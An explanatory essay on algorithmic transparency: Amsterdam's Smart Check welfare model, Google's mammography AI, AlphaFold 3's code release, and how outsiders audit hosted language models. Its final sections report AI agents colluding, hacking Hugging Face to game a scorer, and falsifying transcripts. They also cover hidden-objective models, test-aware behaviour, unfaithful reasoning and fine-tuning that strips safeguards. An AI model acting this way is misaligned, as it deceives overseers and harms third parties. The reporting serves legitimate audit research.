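### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. The government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam officials wanted to show that a city could use such technology fairly.

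The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for Smart Check's code, data and documents in January 2023. The city complied immediately, although Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere. Lighthouse published its investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in June 2025. The full article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods.

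Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over selecting applications for investigation, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they examined. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

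Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of additive model as the readable pneumonia model. It used 15 features, including previous welfare benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background, and knew that other features might reveal it too.

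The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could have learned to flag that group too often. The city also admitted that its staff had labelled cases as "investigation-worthy" partly on subjective grounds.

### The bias tests

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before automating a task, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

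How unfair the model looked depended on what the testers counted. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model, converted here to numbers per 1,000 applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

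The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by every measure in the table except the one in the third row. By that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse, because its flags on them were more often mistaken. As with COMPAS, no model can satisfy all of these standards when the groups have different rates of genuine errors.

The city chose the second row. It wanted wrongful investigations to affect the same share of each group because they do real harm to innocent people. But this standard doesn't give innocent people in the two groups the same chance of avoiding a wrongful flag. According to these figures, about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it would meet the city's standard, but an innocent applicant would have a 34% chance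 of being flagged if non-Dutch and a 26% chance if Dutch.

The developers tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, so that both groups had 50 suspicious cases. The developers would adjust the unsuspicious cases in the opposite direction, so that the model would not learn to associate a non-Western nationality with suspicion.

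The reweighting worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the reweighting made things even worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not checked for this, and the problem was found only because Lighthouse had asked for separate results for parents.

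Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for two large groups could hide unequal results within them. For example, the model could treat migrants fairly on average while discriminating against migrant women. Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical, because each one contains fewer people and the results become less reliable.

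### The benefit recipients who wanted the project stopped

In the autumn of 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. After the council's criticism, the developers reduced the number of features and dropped age. But in March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council considered it disproportionate to run every application through an algorithm when only about 3% were fraudulent.

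The city went ahead anyway, with approval from its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. The council's input on the design was valuable, but the notice's short description doesn't mention that the council had asked the city to stop.

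More information about the model would probably not have changed the members' minds. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said the group had distrusted the project from the start, and the pilot's manager doubted that they would ever have supported it. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended tool and was still pursuing a bad idea. He suggested building an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

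Elected politicians had even less influence. One city council member learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after the city had been working on it for years, and she felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### Results of the 2023 pilot

In 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers normally did, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also came back, but in the other direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

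It's unclear whether the city could directly compare the model with its caseworkers. Lighthouse says this was impossible because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first selection during the pilot. But according to the joint article, a human reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the comparison used earlier results from different applicants.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many suspicious cases can easily overestimate the risk. If 7% of real applications deserve an investigation and the training cases are otherwise typical, an application with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving one. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this problem.

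The bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Even if the model treated both sexes equally, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size is weak evidence about moderate gaps between groups. It also can't show that the model was fair, and the project manager acknowledged that the city couldn't be sure it wasn't discriminating.

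The team wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

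The decision returned the selection to caseworkers, although the city's analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said her group had always thought so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

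### What openness changed

If the state described SyRI accurately, SyRI was technically simpler than Smart Check, because people chose its indicators in advance instead of having a computer learn them from past cases. But outsiders could examine only Smart Check. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fully readable rules written by hand can discriminate. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of unemployment could disadvantage women on maternity leave.

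Smart Check illustrates this limit. Its developers could read every feature but still could not foresee which groups it would wrongly flag. They discovered the bias by counting the model's mistakes for each group, which required access to its results but could also have been done with a black box.

That access was incomplete because privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the data, and it suggests that other governments could allow outside audits in a similar way.

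*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) distinguishes between disclosing a system and explaining it. Disclosure lets outsiders examine the original material and draw their own conclusions. An explanation contains only what the owner chooses to tell them, and they may be unable to check it. The "simple decision tree" in the SyRI case was an explanation of this kind, while Amsterdam's release of its code was disclosure.

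Busuioc and her co-authors think accountability requires both disclosure and somebody who can demand answers and impose consequences. The Participation Council knew enough about Smart Check to object to it in 2022, but had no power to stop it. An official ended the project more than a year and a half later, after the city's own test went badly. Giving individuals more rights might not satisfy such critics either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

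### Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register

The Dutch government runs a public Algorithm Register, where government bodies describe the algorithms they use or are developing. Amsterdam submitted Smart Check in the spring of 2023. Residents can learn from such a register that a system exists, which the people in SyRI's files often had no way of knowing. Journalists and researchers can also use it to start their research.

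Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the model's purpose and the types of data it used, and links to a privacy assessment. It also explains that an investigator would check each flagged application and another employee would make the final decision.

But the entry is misleading about how well the model worked. In June 2026, it listed Smart Check as out of use since September 2023, but still included claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. These claims date from before the pilot, which contradicted them. The entry doesn't include the pilot's results or the reason it ended. The start date field is empty, and the text puts the pilot between April and July, while Lighthouse dates it from June to August.

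Somebody had edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the model went out of use and three months after the joint investigation appeared. A resident who read only the register could conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a fair and effective model. An entry can therefore look complete and still leave out the most important result, though one case doesn't show how common such omissions are.

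The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk AI systems to be registered once its postponed rules for them take effect. To help people evaluate a model, a register would need to include the model's error rates in actual use, with the date and sample size of each test. Amsterdam already has these figures for Smart Check and could add them without revealing anything about individual applicants.

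## Scientific models published without their code

Amsterdam could hand over Smart Check's code because the city wasn't selling it, but a company that publishes a model in a scientific journal often plans to sell it. Other scientists expect the paper to be reproducible, meaning that it includes enough detail for them to repeat the work, while the company wants to withhold whatever a competitor could copy. Two papers in Nature about Google models led to public arguments over this conflict.

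### A mammogram reader that nobody else could rebuild

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) presented a Google Health system that looks for cancer in mammograms, the x-ray pictures used in breast screening, and reported that it could surpass human experts. Among healthy women, the system cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points in American data and 1.2 points in British data. It also missed fewer cancers.

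Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) complained in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that no outsider could check these results, because Google had released neither the code nor a full description of how it had trained the system. They did not claim that the results were wrong.

The system combines three neural networks, which examine suspicious spots (lesions), whole breasts and whole cases. Training adjusts the numbers inside each network a little at a time, and the developers choose settings that control the adjustments. Haibe-Kains and colleagues listed the settings they could find in the paper:

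| Setting | What it controls | Lesion network | Breast network | Case network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each adjustment | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
| Learning rate schedule | How that size changes during training | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimizer | Rule for making the adjustments | Stated | Stated | Missing |
| Momentum | How far earlier adjustments carry over | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
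| Batch size | Number of examples per adjustment | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Epochs | Length of training | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. If each missing setting had only three plausible values, there would be 3^8, or 6,561, combinations to try. The paper also left out the settings for augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures to make them more varied. A team that rebuilt the system and got worse results could not have known whether Google's claim or the team's own guesses were wrong.

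### Google's reasons for holding back

McKinney and six Google colleagues replied alongside the published criticism. They thanked the critics for noticing the omitted settings and published those settings in an addendum, so the criticism got part of the paper corrected. They also pointed out that any researcher could apply for the larger of their two datasets, a British collection called OPTIMAM, and that another group had already published results on it. The American images in the other dataset belonged to a hospital system, and Google had no right to share them.

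They refused to release the rest of the code or the trained model, for several reasons:

- Much of the unreleased code moved data around and coordinated Google's own computers, so it would be of little use to anybody else. The main building blocks were already public.
- Regulators commonly treat such a model as a medical device, and people could misuse one released without oversight. It was also unsettled who would be liable for its mistakes.
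- A trained model can reveal information about the patients whose data went into it.
- Developing medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

These reasons don't all apply to the same material. Liability is a reason to withhold a working model, but nobody can diagnose a patient with training code alone. Readers might still find mistakes in code that only runs on Google's computers. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had also suggested that authors who can't share their images should release the model's prediction and the correct answer for each case, so that others could recalculate the error rates. The reply didn't discuss that suggestion separately, and said only that Google was being very cautious with anything derived from patient data.

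The privacy argument is stronger for the trained model. The critics mentioned differential privacy, a family of techniques that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, but McKinney and his co-authors said researchers were still studying how to protect vulnerable models. For data that can't be shared, the critics suggested letting a few trained, independent investigators examine it and verify the analysis. That would have met most of Google's concerns, including the commercial one.

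### What a live test found six years later

Google continued to develop the system. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an updated version on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They counted every cancer that was found within 39 months. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled about 65 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 55 for the human reader.

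They then ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care, and it recalled far too many women. It recalled 11.3% at one service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. The researchers had set the thresholds using mammograms from about 2016, but the live test took place in late 2023 and early 2024. In between, clinics had bought new machines and human readers had become more selective. In the earlier data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one. The researchers raised the thresholds after about two weeks, which lowered the system's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' 4.7%.

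Publishing the training code in 2020 would probably not have exposed this problem, because it only appears when an old threshold is applied to new machines and patients. A copy of the model that hospitals could run might have exposed it. A screening service could have run the model silently on a few thousand recent mammograms, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis alarm, and compared its recall rate with the staff's. The concern about releasing an unapproved medical device is much weaker for a test like that.

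Kelly and colleagues' study isn't strictly an external validation, because its authors include Google employees as well as staff from the health service and universities, and two of them had signed the 2020 reply. As a precaution, however, they replaced women whose images Google had already used to train or test the system.

The system also caused trouble by not showing its reasons. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren and colleagues (2026) had human panels settle cases in which the system might replace one of the two usual readers. The panels saw the areas it had marked as suspicious, but not its scores. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own summary of the research, reports that the panels wrongly overruled the system on 93 women who had cancer. Most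 of these cancers were hard to spot and came to light only later. Xi and Golden want better explanations of the system's results, though nobody has shown that explanations would have changed the panels' minds. The health service's software also requires a reason for every recall, and the system doesn't supply one.

### AlphaFold 3 and its ten predictions a day

The second argument was about biology. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of molecules in its chain. AlphaFold 3, described in a Nature paper in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

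DeepMind released the code and trained model for AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 it offered only pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the method that a computer can't run) and a website where people could request predictions for non-commercial purposes. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024), an open letter to Nature's editors, protested that releasing only these made the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims impossible to verify. More than 1,050 people endorsed the letter, including Haibe-Kains.

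Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature. He repeatedly asked for the code and never got it, so he had to judge software he couldn't run in full.

The website limited each user to ten predictions a day, so one person would need 100 days to test the model on 1,000 known structures. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) called the complaint about this limit ridiculous. He put the limit at 20 a day and calculated that a dozen students could run 7,000 structures a month.

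His arithmetic is about right, but extra students could not have got around the website's other restriction. The site accepted only certain small molecules, so users couldn't enter a new drug-like compound of their own. Outsiders therefore had no way to test one of the paper's central claims, that its model could predict how such compounds bind.

### Why DeepMind withheld the code

Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when authors want to withhold code, including possible implications for biosecurity. A tool that predicts how molecules attach to proteins could conceivably help someone design a harmful molecule. But an opinion article in Undark noted that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason for withholding code.

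The company's stated reason was partly commercial. *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a Nature news story reprinted by Human Progress, reports that DeepMind thought the website struck the right balance between access for researchers and the company's commercial interests. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs.

Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, but they object to a company getting the prestige of a scientific paper for what they consider a product announcement. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article gave the best answer, arguing that science gains more from a restricted publication than from a company keeping its discovery to itself. A journal that insisted on full disclosure might get fewer papers from industry.

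None of this explains why Dunbrack couldn't see the code under a confidentiality agreement, as Cofone proposes for auditors. With access, he might have found errors before publication.

### Whether a description of the method is enough

In both disputes, the publisher or the developers argued that a detailed description could substitute for code. McKinney and his co-authors believed that experts in deep learning could learn from and build on their approach, and Skipper told Retraction Watch that pseudocode helps others reproduce a result. Wankowicz and colleagues expected it would take months to turn AlphaFold 3's pseudocode into a working program with similar performance.

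Doboszewski and Elder discuss the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how it is written in code, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and the input data. Pseudocode mostly provides the first kind of knowledge. A programming error falls under the second, and most of the settings missing from the mammography paper fall under the third.

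Some scientists set out to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the description. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that Mohammed AlQuraishi's group had started on a version that people could retrain, possibly on private data. So the pseudocode was useful, but a rebuilt model that works well doesn't prove that the original does, and one that works badly may have been rebuilt incorrectly.

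The same problem came up when two Retraction Watch commenters compared AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind chess program, with Leela Chess Zero, a version that volunteers had built from the published description. One commenter thought Leela was clearly weaker, and the other thought it had overtaken AlphaZero years ago. The first commenter says DeepMind never let outsiders use AlphaZero and published only a collection of its games. If so, outsiders can't settle the matter by having the two programs play each other.

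### The release in November 2024

After more than 500 people signed the letter, AlphaFold 3's developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They published the code on 11 November 2024. Academics can also request the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. According to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a message to a software mailing list, approval takes two or three days.

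| | May 2024 | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Pseudocode | Pseudocode and code |
| Number of predictions | Ten a day on the website | As many as a lab's own computers can manage |
| Drug-like molecules | Only those the website accepted | A lab's own compounds |
| Trained weights | Nobody outside the developers | Academics, on request |
| Commercial use | No | No |

The weights are important because few universities can afford to train such a model. A lab that has measured how 200 of its own compounds attach to a protein can now use the weights to predict all 200 structures and count how often the model puts the compound in the wrong place, which it could not have done in May. If the lab has never published those measurements, they can't have been in the model's training data.

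The quick promise suggests that the biosecurity obstacle could be overcome, although DeepMind can still turn away suspicious applicants because it approves each request for the weights.

It's harder to say whether the release made the science better. The best evidence that access leads to improvement comes from AlphaFold 2. Wankowicz and colleagues write that scientists extended its open code to design new proteins and to predict how several proteins assemble, without needing DeepMind's permission. Any improvements from AlQuraishi's rebuild can't simply be credited to the release of AlphaFold 3, because his group began months earlier, working from the pseudocode.

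The mammography system also counts against the claim that closed models don't improve. Google updated it, tested it on far more women and found the problem with the thresholds, all without publishing the code. We can't know whether outsiders would have found the problem sooner if the code had been open during those six years. But Google chose when to run the live test and on which patients, and a hospital that suspected a problem in 2021 had no copy to test.

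### Journal policies and the closed successors

Nature already had written policies about making code available to reviewers and readers when it published AlphaFold 3. About a week after the protest letter, it defended itself in an unsigned editorial, which Wankowicz and colleagues quote. According to the editorial, editors consider any reason for withholding code and may decline a paper if important code is unavailable. The letter's writers objected that this lets Nature hold different organisations to different standards, generally without telling readers why.

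Stricter rules are possible even where data are sensitive. Haibe-Kains and colleagues point to genomics, where scientists have shared complicated software and sensitive data for decades under clear, enforced guidelines. A journal could also keep its exceptions but print the reason for each one and whether any reviewer had run the model. Readers of the AlphaFold 3 paper would then have known that Dunbrack had not been able to run the model.

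The 2026 papers on the mammography system are more informative than the 2020 original was at first. Warren and colleagues report that Google trained the new version on data from 76,142 women, about 84% of them British. Kelly and colleagues describe the changes to its design in a supplement and say that other researchers can apply for the test images, a process that takes two to 12 weeks. A competitor can use the images to test its own model on the same kind of patients, but nobody can check Google's results without a copy of Google's model.

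Google also has a stronger commercial interest in protecting the system than it did in 2020. It licensed the system to the breast-imaging company iCAD in 2022, and in 2023 the two signed a 20-year agreement to sell it worldwide, according to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*. They are now seeking regulatory approval, and regulators may see material that the journal's readers never saw. Journals have even less influence over commercial language models, which companies can launch without publishing a scientific paper.

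## Language models that outsiders can only query

When AlphaFold 3 came out, scientists outside Google DeepMind could test it only through a website. Many commercial language models have only ever been available in a similar way, as hosted models. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and users send it text and get text back, either in a chat window or through an API, which lets their own software send the questions. Hosted models are opaque through both secrecy and complexity, since the company withholds the model and nobody could follow its calculations even with access to it.

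### What the user can't see

Users of a hosted model don't get its trained weights. Developers also disclose little about the training data, which makes test results hard to interpret. A model that gets 90% of exam questions right may have been trained on the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it examined adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

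Companies also usually add their own instructions, called a system prompt, to the user's question. Suppose an airline's chat assistant keeps steering customers away from refunds. The model may have learned to do this in training, or the airline may have asked for it in one sentence of the system prompt. The customer gets the same unhelpful answer in both cases. But the airline could delete the sentence in a minute, while the model's developer would have to do any retraining.

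Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may see only a summary of it. A separate filter may block a question or an answer, so a refusal may not come from the model.

The company can change all of this after release without changing the product's name. It can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, or store the weights less precisely to save money. This makes decisions harder to contest. If a benefits office uses a hosted model to read applicants' letters and the model misreads one, the company may have replaced it by the time the appeal is heard. Running the letter through the system again would then test a different model from the one that made the mistake.

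### A test result that lasted three months

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented how much an update can change a model's answers. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%. OpenAI had announced the new version, but not that it would answer such questions differently. If a researcher had published the March score as GPT-4's, a reader who repeated the test on the June version would have got a much lower score.

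The drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, because the June version was probably answering "not prime" nearly every time. A model that always gives that answer would score 50% on the mixed test and 0% on a test of only prime numbers. The June version scored close to 50% on the mixed test. In an earlier draft, the researchers had tested only primes, and GPT-4's score had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

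Outsiders could make this comparison because OpenAI offered both versions under dated names. Once a company withdraws the old version, outsiders can't repeat the comparison. All 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' study published a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire versions.

### What auditors can learn from queries

An auditor could get more access than an ordinary user. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which allows only queries. They distinguish it from white-box access to the model's internals and outside-the-box access to information about its development and deployment. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, so they had an interest in auditors getting more access.

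Querying a model is a good way to measure how often it fails on ordinary questions, and outsiders tested Epic's sepsis alarm in much the same way. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it has some merit for average error rates.

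Rare failures are much harder to find with queries. Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 typical questions and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

If users send ten million questions a day, that would mean 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's questions resemble the users'. Someone who wants to misuse the model will look for strange wording that makes it fail, and a sample of typical questions is unlikely to include that wording.

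Queries also test the whole product at once. If the product refuses to help with a crime, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request. This matters if the company later sells the same model without the filter. A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

### What access to the weights adds

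An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output. She can then keep changing the input in the direction that makes a failure more likely, instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with pictures, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", but researchers have found ways around this. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to try.

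Some attack prompts that researchers computed on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so keeping those models' weights secret didn't protect them from this kind of attack. An auditor who can only send queries may find such failures too, but she has to rely on attacks computed on one model working on another.

White-box access also allows interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal signals represent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to users' politics. She can query the model as a conservative and then as a liberal, but even a hundred matching pairs of answers don't rule out a difference in the next pair. If she has the weights, she can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal signals. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model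 won't tailor its answers, though a better classifier might succeed. Success would show only that the signals contain the information, not that the model uses it.

The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this may suppress an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. An auditor can run the same kind of fine-tuning to find out what someone who stole the model could do with it.

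### What documents and training data add

Outside-the-box access covers material such as training data, source code and the company's own test results. The test results let auditors focus on what the company hasn't tested. They also show whether the company knew about a flaw and released the model anyway, which auditors couldn't learn by examining the weights.

Training data can help auditors trace a problem to its source. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

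In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

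The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team lacked access, and researchers had planted the flaw. It also doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough, because the successful teams had the training data too.

Models can sometimes recognise a test, which now gives auditors another reason to want more than queries. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing only the finished model. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its results don't show how it will treat real users. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that when its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases. An outsider with only an ordinary account couldn't have run this experiment.

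### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers tell the public about their main models. Its December 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the system prompt for at least one product. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for reports. Seven agreed, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

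| What the indicators cover | Number of indicators | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model, including data, computing power and cost | 34 | 9.2 | 0 | 34 |
| The model itself, including tests, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 | 28 |
| Use after release, including policies, monitoring and impact | 36 | 17.8 | 7 | 33 |

The companies scored about 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts others would need to repeat them.

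The average isn't directly comparable with the previous year's 58, though headlines reported a collapse in transparency. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and some became stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

The drop in companies' willingness to take part is better evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Some companies also withheld information they had released before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

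IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM estimated its model had cost about $10 million, and companies that spend far more have more to protect. Wan and colleagues also point out that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose their training data.

The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their models are safe or their statements are true. It covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since released newer flagship models.

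### What investigators found in OpenAI's records

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. OpenAI was running these agents on a cybersecurity test and had meant to isolate them from each other.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

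The researchers also had around 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning, which provided evidence about motive. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

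Outsiders could not have discovered this by querying the models. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but someone chatting with one copy would not have seen what happened when hundreds of agents pooled their work.

The researchers also needed to know how OpenAI had set up the test. The agents assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent much of their effort trying to get around that check. As the researchers understood it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. From the transcripts alone, the researchers could have learned what the agents expected, but not that the agents were wrong.

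Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the researchers found were small experiments. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The model made mistakes that they sometimes didn't notice for a while. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

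OpenAI controlled much of what the researchers saw and published. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, it provided a much larger one. The researchers then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts. The results suggested that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the messages on the main board.

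OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the researchers to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than 100. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they note in the report. But the earlier incidents during training, and the company's investigation and planned remedies, were outside their scope. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

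### Why written reasoning is an imperfect window

The agents' reasoning was unusually revealing. It would help if companies published what their models write before answering, but that reasoning may leave out some of what affected the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader of the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that had changed it. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may differ.

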